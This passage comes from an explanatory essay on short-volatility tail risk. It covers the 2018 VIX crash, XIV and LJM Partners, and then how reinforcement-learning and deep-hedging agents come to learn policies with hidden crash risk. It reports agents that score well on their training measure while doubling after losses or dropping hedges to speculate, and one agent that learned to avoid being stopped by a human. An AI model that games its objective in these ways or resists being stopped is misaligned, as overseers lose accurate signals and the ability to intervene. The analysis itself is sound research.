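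A backtest of XIV's strategy on past prices would have been misleading. Before 5 February 2018, the largest one-day rise in the VIX in data going back to 1990 was 64.2 per cent, in February 2007. VIX futures usually rise less than the VIX in a crisis, so the backtest would have shown bad days but no loss close to 96 per cent. Including the 2008 crash would not have revealed the risk, because no day in that crisis came close either, and exchange-traded VIX products did not exist until 2009. In the model, the funds increase the rise from the 20 per cent that a backtest would record to the 87 per cent that the live strategy would face.

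Even an investor with only $10,000 in XIV was exposed to this problem. Her own money had no effect on prices, but XIV had to trade for all its investors at once, alongside other products following the same formula, so her loss depended on how much everyone else had invested. LTCM's imitators had created a similar danger in 1998, though nobody could have calculated their trades in advance. The sizes and multiples of the VIX funds were public, so a researcher could have estimated their forced purchases and added them to the test.

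### LJM Partners

LJM Partners, a Chicago firm, lost about 80 per cent of its clients' money in the same two trading days without using inverse VIX products. It and a sister company sold options on S&P 500 futures, mostly out-of-the-money puts, and kept the premiums. They managed about $1.3 billion, some of it in a mutual fund, Preservation & Growth, that was open to ordinary investors and aimed to earn 8 to 12 per cent a year. The losses came to more than $1 billion.

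Most of what is known about LJM's risk management comes from allegations by US regulators. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2021), investors kept asking how much they could lose in an extreme market, and the founder, Anthony Caine, wrote in an email that the honest answer was ugly: "Hell I would run." LJM told investors that the worst daily loss for Preservation & Growth would be about 20 per cent, supposedly based on events such as the 2008 crisis. The chief risk officer had allegedly arrived at that figure by doubling the fund's worst daily loss so far, about 9 per cent, and rounding up.

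This method estimates the worst case from the fund's own record, which began only in 2013. LJM also ran proper stress tests every day, which regularly projected losses well above 20 per cent and sometimes close to or above 100 per cent. The *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2021), filed by the CFTC, the futures markets regulator, alleges that LJM dismissed those results as improbable.

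LJM then took more risk because low volatility meant low premiums. From October 2017 it sold more puts, with strike prices closer to the market, to try to reach its return targets. In its own reports, LJM estimated how much Preservation & Growth would lose if the S&P 500 fell by 5 per cent and implied volatility rose by half. The estimated loss rose from 18.6 per cent at the start of October to 61.4 per cent on 31 January. Meanwhile, LJM assured investors in newsletters that it was keeping its risk consistent.

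In mid-January the risk officer recommended closing positions, and the portfolio manager, Anish Parvataneni, had a plan to do so that day. The SEC alleges that Caine refused because closing them would have meant a losing quarter. He kept a dangerous position open in the hope of recovering a small loss, though he did not double it after each loss as Leeson had.

On the evening of 5 February, LJM's broker ordered it to close all its remaining positions. The rush for VIX futures may have made this more expensive, because dealers who sell VIX futures can hedge by buying S&P 500 options, and LJM had to buy back options on the same market. But the firm's own stress report had shown that a much milder shock could cause a loss of more than 60 per cent, so the size of its positions explains most of the damage.

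In June 2025, the defendants agreed to final judgments in the SEC's case without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, 2025). Caine had to pay a penalty of $500,000 and Parvataneni $200,000, and they and the firms also had to give up about $3.8 million in gains, plus interest. The CFTC filed a proposed settlement of its own case, according to FX News Group's *CFTC reaches settlement in lawsuit against LJM Funds Management*.

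### Smaller multiples

ProShares kept SVXY open but changed its multiple from −1 to −0.5 at the end of February 2018. It also cut the multiple of UVXY, its fund that gains when volatility rises, from 2 to 1.5. These changes reduced L(L − 1) in the rebalancing formula from 2 to 0.75 for both funds. For the same assets and the same rise in futures, each fund therefore buys less than half as much as before. A fund with a multiple of −0.5 would have lost 48 per cent on 5 February from the same rise in futures.

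These products also held less money. By 23 March, the three largest that remained held $1.6 billion in total. L(L − 1) was at most 2 for each of them, so a 10 per cent rise in futures would have forced them to buy at most $320 million, compared with $770 million before the crash. Cboe later moved the daily settlement of VIX futures to 4:00 pm, so the funds no longer have to buy after the stock market has closed.

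SVXY survived the crash of March 2020, when the VIX closed above 80, and the spike of August 2024, when it briefly passed 65. SVIX, which another company opened in 2022, returned to the old multiple of −1 and also survived August 2024. VIX futures did not double in a day in either episode. If they had in August 2024, SVIX would have lost everything.

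## Why would a learning algorithm settle on such a policy?

Suppose that at every step an agent can either play the toy game from earlier or take a safe action that always pays 0.2. The game loses 0.51 per step on average because of its 1 per cent chance of losing 150, so the safe action is better by 0.71 on average. But in a stretch of training without a crash, playing pays 1 every time and looks better by 0.8. An algorithm that trains only on such stretches will learn to play, even if its code has no mistakes.

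### Learning from calm episodes

Many algorithms keep a running estimate of what each action pays. A simple value update moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest reward:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

If both estimates start at zero and the agent tries each action 20 times without a crash, its estimate is 0.88 for the game and 0.18 for the safe action. An agent that picks the action with the higher estimate will play the game from then on.

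Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each action directly. They subtract a baseline, usually the average reward the agent expects, from each reward to get the action's advantage. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and actions with a negative advantage become less likely. If the agent plays half the time during a calm stretch, its baseline is 0.6, so playing has an advantage of +0.4 and the safe action has −0.4. Every step therefore makes the agent more likely to play, whichever action it took. *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (Wang, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski, 2026) uses an update of this kind to train an agent that decides when to close positions in S&P 500 options.

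If the agent can also choose its stake, the largest one looks best in calm data. At ten times the stake, playing appears to beat the safe action by 9.8 but is actually worse by 5.3. The update is also about twelve times larger, so the agent learns to take the worst available action fastest.

A simulator that produces crashes at the right rate would correct this on average. But if each update uses ten plays, about nine updates in ten contain no crash and push the policy towards playing, while the tenth pushes it much harder the other way. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that if all the reward comes from an event with probability ε, the policy-gradient signal in one sample is at most √ε times the noise. For a 1 per cent event that limit is a tenth, so it takes about a hundred samples for the signal to match the noise. The paper applies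 this to rare successes, but the algebra also works for rare losses.

The timing of crashes during training also matters. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves that the policy gradient shrinks towards zero as a policy puts nearly all its probability on one outcome. In the standard two-action version, the effect of a crash is proportional to its advantage times the probability of not playing. That is about 151 × 0.5, or 75, for an agent that plays half the time, and about 151 × 0.001, or 0.15, for one that plays 99.9 per cent of the time. The same crash therefore changes the second agent's policy about 500 times less. As a result, a long calm period early in training can leave a habit that the first few crashes hardly change.

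### Keeping the best of ten runs

Developers usually train or test several versions and keep the best, which can favour the game even if no agent learns anything. By the crash-free-record formula, an agent that always plays has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps without a crash. If a developer makes ten independent runs, the chance that at least one is crash-free is

1 − (1 − 0.366)^10 ≈ 99%

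The best run will then show a profit of 100, compared with 20 for the safe action. If only five of the ten agents play and the other five take the safe action, one of the players still comes first 90 per cent of the time.

Picking the best of several runs favours doubling just as much. A gambler who can cover seven bets has a 46 per cent chance of winning 100 rounds in a row, so the best of ten such runs has no lost rounds 99.8 per cent of the time.

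Evolutionary search repeats this selection over many generations. Suppose 10 of 100 agents always play and the other 90 are always safe. Each runs for 100 steps, and the search keeps the ten highest scorers and makes ten copies of each. On average, about 3.7 of the players avoid a crash and finish ahead of every safe agent, so the second generation has about 37 players. About 13 of those avoid a crash, which is enough to fill all ten places, so the third generation is all players.

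Backtests on the same historical period aren't independent, but selecting the best result can still favor a policy with hidden tail risk. If the period had no crash, agents with such policies win every comparison. If it had one, the winner may be an agent that happened to be out of the market that day, and a developer who tries enough variants will find one by accident.

Wang and colleagues' careful study shows how hard this is to avoid. They trained an agent to manage short straddles under twelve reward settings, using data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the crashes of February 2018 and March 2020. But they ranked the settings on episodes from 2022 and 2023. The ranking penalised the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, but only outcomes from those two years.

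They also tested the finished agent with and without a tail-risk penalty in its reward. Over a test period from January 2024 to June 2026, removing the penalty raised the average return from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent and the largest drawdown (fall from a previous peak) only from 4.0 to 4.2 per cent. The difference in return is well within the variation between training runs, but a developer choosing by return would still have dropped the penalty. Wang and colleagues warn that the period had no sustained shock like 2008 or March 2020, so drawdowns could be larger than the roughly 4 per cent seen here.

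### Rewards that leave out part of the loss

Reward clipping replaces rewards above 1 with 1 and rewards below −1 with −1. A DeepMind system did this so that one algorithm could learn many Atari games with very different scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts as 1. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out that the agent then maximises how often it gets rewards rather than their sum, which sometimes leads to qualitatively different behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the warning.

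In the toy game, clipping turns the loss of 150 into a loss of 1, and the average reward for playing becomes

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.98

With clipped rewards, the agent should play even if its training data contain many crashes. Clipping removes the reason to raise the stake, since a gain of 10 also counts as 1, but it also removes any reason to keep the stake small.

Ending the episode at bankruptcy has a similar effect if the agent can't lose more than it has. An agent that starts with 20 of capital and plays for up to 100 steps has a 37 per cent chance of finishing with 120 and otherwise finishes with nothing. Its average gain is about 24, compared with 20 from the safe action. The game is now better for the agent because its lenders cover the rest of the loss, which averages about 56. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives a simpler example,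 in which an agent can take a sure 1 or toss a coin for +10 or −10. If the agent expects not to have to pay the −10, the coin toss is worth 5 to it.

Bankruptcy can also make an agent more cautious, because a bankrupt agent loses everything it would have earned later. Over 1,000 steps the safe action earns 200, while an agent that always plays will almost certainly be ruined, so always playing is no longer the better policy. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a human expert could end the episode by stopping the agent. The agent learned to avoid being stopped above all else, even with no explicit penalty.

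Which effect is stronger depends on how the algorithm accounts for the early ending. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies a method that trains agents on the states they later reach. A failure cuts the list of future states short, but the method rescales the remaining states as if the list were complete, so the failure is largely missing from the learning signal. Some agents learned to reach their goal and crash shortly afterwards. A trading agent that reaches its profit target with a large position still open could be making the same mistake.

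An episode can also end before the agent's positions have been settled. Suppose the agent receives a premium of 1 for each insurance contract it sells, and each contract has a 1 per cent chance of a claim of 151, payable 50 steps later. This has the same average loss as the toy game. If the agent sells one contract at every step of a 100-step episode, it collects 100 premiums but faces claims on only the first 50 contracts:

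100 − 50 × 1.51 = 24.5

That is more than the 20 from the safe action. The agent could earn 60 with no recorded risk by taking the safe action for 50 steps and then selling insurance for the remaining 50, but it would leave behind contracts with expected claims of 75.5.

Revaluing open positions at the end would fix this example if the valuation were right. Rewards based only on realised profit, such as the one in the *Hamiltonian Flow* paper, can have the same problem unless the environment closes every position. Wang and colleagues' environment cash-settles any open straddle at expiry.

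A related error comes from how the software labels the end of an episode. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for training environments, distinguishes termination, when the task is over, from truncation, when time runs out. An algorithm that treats truncation as termination ignores any later gains or losses, even if the agent still has a position in unsettled puts. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) corrects this by adding the estimated value of the final state. In a small grid world, the corrected agent learned to go for the most rewarding goal and the standard one did not. But the correction relies on the agent's estimates, and an agent trained in calm markets will probably overvalue that position.

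Another remedy is to run each episode past its normal limit until the reward left out is negligible. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a formula for the number of extra steps, based on the largest possible reward. If each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, getting the omitted reward below 1 takes about 460 extra steps when no reward is larger than 1 in size. If a loss of 150 is possible, it takes about 960, but a designer who has never seen that loss would add only 460.

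### Missing data or a misweighted objective?

An agent may learn a dangerous policy because its training included no crashes, or because it included many but the objective gave them too little weight. These two failures need different fixes, though people often treat them as the same.

The table compares an agent that maximises its average reward with one that maximises the average of its worst 5 per cent of steps, which amounts to minimising CVaR at the 95 per cent level. The version of the toy game with a rare loss of 50 separates the two agents well because it is worth playing on average. The safe action scores +0.2 in every case.

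| Training data | Score for playing, average reward | Score for playing, worst 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No crashes | +1, so it plays | +1, so it plays |
| One crash in 100 steps | +0.49, so it plays | −9.2, so it takes the safe action |

Changing the objective won't help if the training data contains no crashes. With the original loss of 150, adding crashes to the data would be enough, because that game loses money on average. With a loss of 50, an agent that maximises average reward would keep playing even after crashes were added. That is what its developers told it to do, so if they can't survive a loss of 50, they chose the wrong objective. Clipping is also a fault in the objective, so more data won't fix it.

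A developer can test for this by adding crashes to the training data at a realistic rate and retraining the agent, though it is hard to know what rate is realistic. If the agent drops the policy, the problem was missing data. If it keeps the policy, the developer should check how the reward formula treats a crash.

In practice, training data often include crashes, but too few to measure them well. At a confidence level of 99 per cent, CVaR is calculated from only the worst ten of 1,000 simulated episodes. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, therefore fit a curve to a larger group of fairly bad losses and use it to estimate the extreme ones. For every training sample size they considered, their hedging agents lost less in extreme scenarios than agents trained on the raw CVaR estimate. The method relies on moderate losses to predict large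 ones, so it would not help in the toy game, which has no outcomes between +1 and the crash.

### What the theory guarantees

Theorists have extended many guarantees for reinforcement learning to heavy-tailed rewards, where extreme outcomes are much more common than under a normal distribution. These guarantees usually limit regret, the total reward an agent gives up compared with the best policy. *Quantile of Means* (2026) shows that its method has the same regret bound for heavy-tailed losses as for bounded ones, up to a constant factor, if the losses have a finite variance and a limited average. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reviews a series of such results, all of which need some assumption about the tail. An agent that doesn't know how heavy the tail is can't match the best rates unless it makes some other structural assumption, according to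 *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026).

The toy game has a finite variance, so an agent that keeps exploring can learn to avoid it. But the standard deviation of a single play is about 15 and the difference the agent has to detect is only 0.71, so it takes about 1,800 plays for that difference to reach two standard errors. By then the agent will have had about 18 crashes and lost about 900 overall. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but a real trader would be bankrupt long before that. The agent would also learn nothing new from replaying the same calm history 1,800 times.

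Some of the methods in this literature can also mislead an agent with little data. A common one, the median of means, splits the rewards into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Suppose 100 plays include one crash and the agent splits them into ten groups of ten. Nine groups average +1 and one averages −14.1, so the median is +1, the same estimate the agent would get if the crash had not happened.

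### People who learn from samples

People have similar trouble with rare events. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa three of six problems, each a choice between two options. Half the students read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes, then chose one for a single draw that counted. Outcomes were in points worth 2 cents each.

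| First option | Second option | Chose the first, from a description | Chose the first, from samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| −3 for sure | 10% chance of −32 | 64% | 28% |
| −3 for sure | 80% chance of −4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

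The third problem is the closest to selling insurance. Of the students who read the description, 36 per cent risked the loss of 32, compared with 72 per cent of those who sampled outcomes. In every problem, the students who sampled gave the rare outcome less weight than those who read about it, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the second.

Much of the reason is that the students took few samples. They typically drew 15 times per problem across both buttons, and 78 per cent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the third problem, all 12 students who had seen the −32 less often than expected chose the button that could produce it, but only 6 of the other 13 did.

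Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's suggestion that the effect is just sampling error, but argue that people underweight rare events beyond that. These explanations resemble missing data and a misweighted objective, and the original experiment has evidence for both. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's samples predicted 75 per cent of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59 per cent. Rare outcomes are less likely to have happened recently, so relying more on recent samples reduces their influence even on people who have seen them.

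The value update from earlier also gives more weight to recent rewards. If the algorithm learns from a long recording of the original toy game, with crashes at exactly the right rate, a crash takes its estimate from about 1 to −14.1, but 28 calm plays bring it back above 0.2. Crashes are 100 steps apart on average, so nearly three-quarters of the time the estimate favours playing. A smaller step size would reduce this problem but slow learning. The comparison with people is limited, though, because the students were playing for cents and most of their "rare" events had a probability of 10 or 20 per cent.

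### The hot stove effect

Learning from experience can also make an agent too cautious. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. A learner that has a bad early experience with an option stops choosing it, so it never finds out that the option was better than it looked.

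In the game with a rare loss of 50, an agent that always picks the action with the higher average so far will stop playing for good if it meets a crash within its first 63 plays, because the crash pulls the game's average below 0.2. The chance of this is 47 per cent, and the agent then forgoes an average of 0.29 per step. In the original game, with a loss of 150, any crash in the first 188 plays has the same effect, but there the agent is right to stop.

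*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) proves a version of this for ε-greedy, a standard algorithm that usually picks the action with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. Given a choice between a sure 0 and a fair gamble between +1 and −1, it eventually chooses the sure 0 almost all the time, although the two are equally good and nobody programmed it to avoid risk. The proof requires the random choices to become rarer over time and the gamble to be symmetric, unlike a gamble with a rare crash. In simulations with asymmetric gambles, the algorithm still avoided risk, but less completely. The paper also gives two corrections, one of which adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried actions.

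Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who keep trying options they dislike, but less often. The bias can persist because these learners collect more data on the options they like, so they correct overestimates faster than underestimates. An agent that overestimates the toy game will eventually correct its estimate too, but only through a crash, and if it is trading real money it may lose too much to continue.

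Policy-gradient agents can get stuck in a similar way. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in repeated auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Some agents learned well at first and then drifted to a policy that earned almost nothing, because they now rarely saw the outcomes they needed to learn to bid better. Smaller or better-controlled updates helped, but some runs still collapsed. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in generative models, which can stop producing rare but excellent outputs and then have little chance to relearn them.

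Whether an agent takes too much or too little risk depends largely on how it trains. An agent that experiences its own crashes and chooses what to try next may well give up on good risks too early. One that trains on a fixed, calm history never experiences a crash, so the hot stove effect doesn't protect it. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the excess caution but also keeps learners in bad options for longer. For example, an agent that needed several crashes before it gave up would stay in more of the good games, but would lose another 150 each time it was wrong.

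## Which trained agents have been seen to do this?

At least one trained agent has learned to double its bets after losses, although its designers trained it to reduce risk. It came from research on deep hedging, which trains a neural network on simulated or historical markets to choose hedging trades that minimise a stated measure of risk. Other agents have abandoned their hedges to speculate, or have sold volatility when given the option.

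### A hedger that learned to double

In *Enhancing Deep Hedging of Options with Implied Volatility Surface Feedback Information*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) trained networks to protect a trader who has sold a call on the S&P 500. The simulated index starts at 100, and the call has a strike price of 100, 63 trading days to run and an average price of $3.89. The trader loses money if the index rises, so she holds some of the index to offset the loss. The standard method, delta hedging, sets the number of shares the way Lo's second fund did to copy a put. She starts with about half a share, buys more as the index rises and sells as it falls.

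The agent replaces this rule. Each day it observes the index, a summary of option prices and its portfolio's value, then chooses how many shares to hold until the next day, borrowing if necessary. Its score depends only on the hedging error at expiry, which is the call's payout minus the value of the hedging portfolio. The simulator reproduces the behaviour of the S&P 500 and its options from 1996 to 2020, which included several crises. François and colleagues trained the agent on 400,000 simulated paths and tested it on another 100,000.

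Networks for this task usually have no upper limit on the number of shares. François and colleagues found that agents built this way tended to double, raising their holding by "several orders of magnitude" after a loss until they had recovered all of it. They then compared an agent of this kind with one that could never borrow more than 100, the starting price of one share. Both agents minimised CVaR at the 95 per cent level, and neither paid trading costs:

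| | With the borrowing limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 0.440 | 0.715 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes | 1.294 | 1.242 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes | 2.502 | 2.622 |
| Average squared loss | 0.241 | 0.327 |
| Average squared error, including gains | 1.205 | 14.650 |

Doubling helped the agent without the limit do better on the one measure it was trained on, the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. The worst 1 per cent became worse, but the average loss in the other 4 per cent fell from about 0.99 to 0.90. The coin gambler makes a similar trade when she turns many small losses into one large one. The agent also had an advantage over her because the simulated index tends to rise, so extra shares make money on average.

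Most of the twelvefold rise in squared error came from gains. With losses excluded, the average squared gain rose from about 0.96 to 14.3. A textbook doubler stops when she reaches her target, so this agent must sometimes have overshot its target by a long way. A huge loss when the recovery doesn't come may be too rare to appear in the table. By the 3/N rule, a disaster that never occurs in 100,000 test paths could still have a probability of up to about 3 in 100,000 per path.

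To illustrate the doubling, François and colleagues plotted one simulated path on which the index stays well below the strike price. The call is then almost worthless, so a hedger should sell most of her shares. The agent without the limit instead bought more shares as its portfolio lost value.

One path is weak evidence for the exact rule the agent had learned. Someone replicating a sold put also buys as the price falls, but only up to a maximum holding, so the size of the agent's increases favours doubling. The agent's inputs also included the value of its portfolio, so it could respond to its losses. But the published comparison covers only one risk measure and one type of option, in a market without trading costs. Such costs would make repeated doubling less attractive.

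Learned hedges do not generally increase tail risk. In the main tests, where every agent had the borrowing limit, the agent trained on 95 per cent CVaR lost an average of 1.27 in its worst 5 per cent of outcomes, compared with 1.80 for delta hedging. It also earned slightly more on average.

### Hedgers that stopped hedging

The same four researchers then tested how much the choice of risk measure matters by training agents at eight CVaR confidence levels, with the borrowing limit still in place (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024, *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*). At the 1 per cent level, an agent's score is the average of its worst 99 per cent of outcomes. This is almost the same as its plain average, so large gains can make up for large losses.

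The agents again had to hedge a sold call with 63 days to run, this time priced at 3.16. They traded only the index, in a simpler simulated market based on S&P 500 returns from 2016 to 2020. Volatility changes from day to day and tends to rise after the index falls. Each agent trained on 400,000 simulated paths, and the results come from 100,000 new ones.

To find out what the agents had added to an ordinary hedge, François and colleagues subtracted the delta hedge from each agent's holding. If the agent held 0.8 shares on a day when the delta hedge called for 0.5, for example, the extra trade was 0.3 shares. They then measured these extra trades as if they were a separate strategy. The table shows six of the eight levels:

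| CVaR confidence level | Average profit from the extra trades | CVaR of the extra trades at that level | Rank correlation between the agent's holding and the delta hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.372 | −1.306 | −0.27 |
| 20% | 1.371 | −0.807 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 1.370 | 0.071 | −0.27 |
| 85% | −0.039 | 1.208 | 0.94 |
| 90% | −0.225 | 1.599 | 0.96 |
| 95% | −0.369 | 2.121 | 0.97 |

At confidence levels of 50 per cent and below, the agents mostly did not hedge. The delta hedge explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation in their holdings, compared with about 80 per cent for the agents at the higher levels. Their extra trades earned 1.37 on average, or 43 per cent of the option's price, but the returns had a fat left tail, meaning extreme losses were fairly common.

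At 85 per cent and above, the extra trades lost a little money on average but improved the hedge. At the 95 per cent level, for instance, the agent's average loss in the worst 5 per cent of outcomes was 3.10, which was 0.12 less than with delta hedging. François and colleagues tested no levels between 50 and 85 per cent, so the change could happen anywhere in that range.

All eight agents, including those that had stopped hedging, beat delta hedging on the measure each was trained on, so developers who checked only that measure would have judged all of them successful.

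The results at the low levels are so similar that these agents probably all learned nearly the same policy. They may borrow the full 100 and hold as much of the index as possible, about 1.03 shares. If the delta hedge averages around 0.6 shares, they would hold about 0.4 shares more than the hedge requires. The simulated index rises by roughly 3.8 per cent over 63 days, so the extra shares would earn about 1.5, which is close to 1.37. A nearly constant holding would also explain why the agents' positions are so weakly related to the delta hedge.

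If that is what they learned, the agents ended up with a put seller's risk without selling any options themselves. A trader who has sold a call for 3.16 and owns one share gains 3.16 whether the index finishes at 110 or 130, because the call's payout cancels the share's gain. She loses 6.84 if it finishes at 90 and 36.84 if it finishes at 60. Ignoring interest, this is the payoff from selling a put with a strike price of 100. François and colleagues describe the behaviour as speculation and don't make this comparison, which the published averages support only indirectly.

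The two experiments together suggest that a high confidence level alone is not enough to prevent this behaviour. The agent that doubled was trained at a 95 per cent confidence level but had no borrowing limit. The agents that stopped hedging had a borrowing limit but a low confidence level, while those with both the limit and a high confidence level kept hedging. However, the experiments used different simulators, so this isn't a clean comparison.

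### A hedge plus a bet

François and colleagues ran the confidence-level test because of a theorem that Horikawa and Nakagawa published in 2024. A statistical arbitrage here is a strategy that costs nothing to start and scores better than doing nothing on the chosen risk measure. Under the theorem, if a statistical arbitrage exists in a complete market, where traders can build any payoff, then the difference between the learned hedge and the delta hedge is itself a statistical arbitrage.

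In a complete market the delta hedge reproduces the option exactly, so any error in the learned hedge must come from the trades the agent adds to the delta hedge. Minimising the risk of the whole hedge therefore means finding the extra trades with the lowest risk score. If some set of extra trades scores better than making none, the agent should choose it, whatever option it was supposed to hedge.

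In an incomplete market, delta hedging leaves an error that some extra trades reduce. This is how the agents at the higher confidence levels could improve the hedge with extra trades that lost money on average. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every learned hedge in a realistic market contains a bet.

In *Deep Hedging* (2021), Buehler, Murray and colleagues at JP Morgan and Imperial College London derived a similar result, using a different measure of risk, for agents that can trade options as well as the index. Their result has two parts, a true hedge and a strategy that seeks profit and ignores the contract being hedged.

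Let Z be the value of the contract to be hedged and G(a) the gain from trading strategy a. With the exponential utility function, a standard way to describe dislike of risk, the agent minimises the average of

e^(−λ(Z + G(a)))

where λ measures how much it dislikes risk. Suppose a₀ is the best strategy for an agent with nothing to hedge, and write the full strategy as a₀ + b. Without trading costs, the gains from the two parts add up, so

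e^(−λ(Z + G(a₀ + b))) = e^(−λG(a₀)) × e^(−λ(Z + G(b)))

The first factor on the right doesn't depend on b. It gives more weight to simulated paths on which a₀ loses money. Because a₀ already takes every worthwhile bet, no strategy makes money on average under these weights. The agent then has no reason to choose b except to hedge the contract.

Buehler and colleagues checked this in a market simulated by a neural network. The task was to hedge a sold digital call, which pays a fixed amount if the index finishes above the strike price, by trading the index and two ordinary calls. The researchers trained one network with nothing to hedge, a second to hedge the digital call on the original paths, and a third to hedge it on the reweighted paths. After they subtracted the first network's trades from the second's, the resulting profits and losses closely matched the third's, so the second network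 had learned both a hedge for the digital call and a separate bet.

The bet also made the hedge fragile. When Buehler and colleagues slightly changed the probabilities of the simulated paths, in a direction that hurt the original strategy, the ordinary network's results became much worse, while those of the network trained on reweighted paths hardly changed. They proposed the reweighting to remove such bets.

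It is less clear what the bet consisted of, because Buehler and colleagues measured its profits but did not count how many puts the agent sold. They note that the S&P 500 had risen for a decade, so a machine trained on that history may learn that selling puts and holding shares is profitable. This is a good reason to expect short-volatility trades from an agent trained on such data, but it does not show which trades their agent made.

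### Agents that can trade options

An agent that can trade options could learn to sell insurance directly. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the doubling experiment, let the agent trade an option as well as the index. The trader in this version had sold a straddle, and the agent could buy a longer-dated option to offset some of the risk. The training objective included a penalty for large losses along the way, intended to stop the agent from doubling.

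This agent showed no sign of rushing to sell more volatility, but it did spend less on insurance. Its early positions differed from those of the standard rule, which François and colleagues attribute to the agent limiting the variance risk premium it paid. Buying less insurance because it is expensive leaves the trader with more of the straddle's risk, at least for a while. The overall hedge was still far better than plain delta hedging, with about a sixth of the average squared error when there were no transaction costs.

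In *Learning by Teaching*, a master's project at the Nova School of Business and Economics in Portugal, Do Carmo trained an agent that showed a more obvious preference for selling volatility. The agent chooses option trades on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Each trading day is a separate episode, in which the agent observes market conditions and either picks one trade from a short list or decides not to trade. The trade runs for five weeks, and the reward is its profit or loss at expiry.

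The iron condor is the only trade on the list that sells volatility. Suppose SPY is at 100. The trader sells a put with a strike price of 95 and a call at 105, and buys a put at 90 and a call at 110 as protection. Suppose she collects 1.50 for the package. She keeps all of it if the price finishes between 95 and 105. If the price falls to 60, she owes 35 on the put she sold and receives 30 on the one she bought, so after counting the 1.50 she loses 3.50, the same as she would lose if the price fell to zero.

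Do Carmo grouped the agent's decisions into two modes. In the first, which covers 94 per cent of days, the agent sold volatility through iron condors 70 per cent of the time. In the second, it never chose iron condors and instead bought options, made limited bets on the direction of the market or stayed out. Iron condors therefore made up about two-thirds of all its decisions.

Do Carmo separately divided the period into six kinds of market conditions, and the agent's behaviour also varied across these. Iron condors were its most common choice in five of them, with shares between 56 and 86 per cent. In the sixth, when the VIX averaged 52, it chose none. The agent seems to sell insurance in calm markets and stop when volatility is very high.

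We have good reasons to doubt that the agent would stop in time in a new crash. The data contain only 220 trading decisions, so the defensive mode is based on about 13 days and the most turbulent conditions on about 6. More importantly, the agent trained on the full period from 2020 to 2024, including the days used to evaluate it. It was rewarded for trades on the crash days of 2020 and may simply have learned which trades worked then.

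The results look more like memorisation than prediction. The agent made money on 95.9 per cent of days, and its average profit was 88 per cent of what someone with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned from the same list. Its largest drawdown was $378, less than its average daily profit of $577. Do Carmo ran several robustness checks, such as measuring profits over different parts of the period and having the agent repeat its decisions, and took the results as evidence of genuine learning. But all the checks used data from the training period, so they can't show how the agent would perform on days outside it.

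The agent also could not sell an unprotected put or double after a loss, because do Carmo left out single options to avoid unlimited risk and every trade had the same size. The project is evidence that an agent may favour short volatility when calm markets dominate its training. It provides little evidence about whether the agent would risk a ruinous loss, because none of the available trades could cause one.

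In *OPHR*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, one agent directly decides when to buy volatility and when to sell it, and another chooses how to hedge the resulting position. In tests on Bitcoin and Ether options with data from 2021 to 2024, the system had higher profits and better risk-adjusted returns than traditional strategies and other machine-learning methods. The returns alone don't show whether the first agent settled on selling volatility.

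In the straddle study by Wang and colleagues, the designers, rather than the agent, chose the short-volatility position. Each trading day, a fixed rule sells a straddle if one is available and enough capital is free. The agent decides only when to buy it back, and can't do so for about the first two trading days. While the position is open, the reward also includes a bonus that grows with the estimated variance risk premium, which encourages the agent to hold the position when the premium looks high.

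Wang and colleagues also chose a sizing rule that increases positions after profits. The portfolio starts with $3 million in 20 equal parts, and the number of straddles each part can sell depends on its current capital. Capital Decimation Partners grew in a similar way, though Wang and colleagues also limit positions with a stress budget and reduce them after losses.

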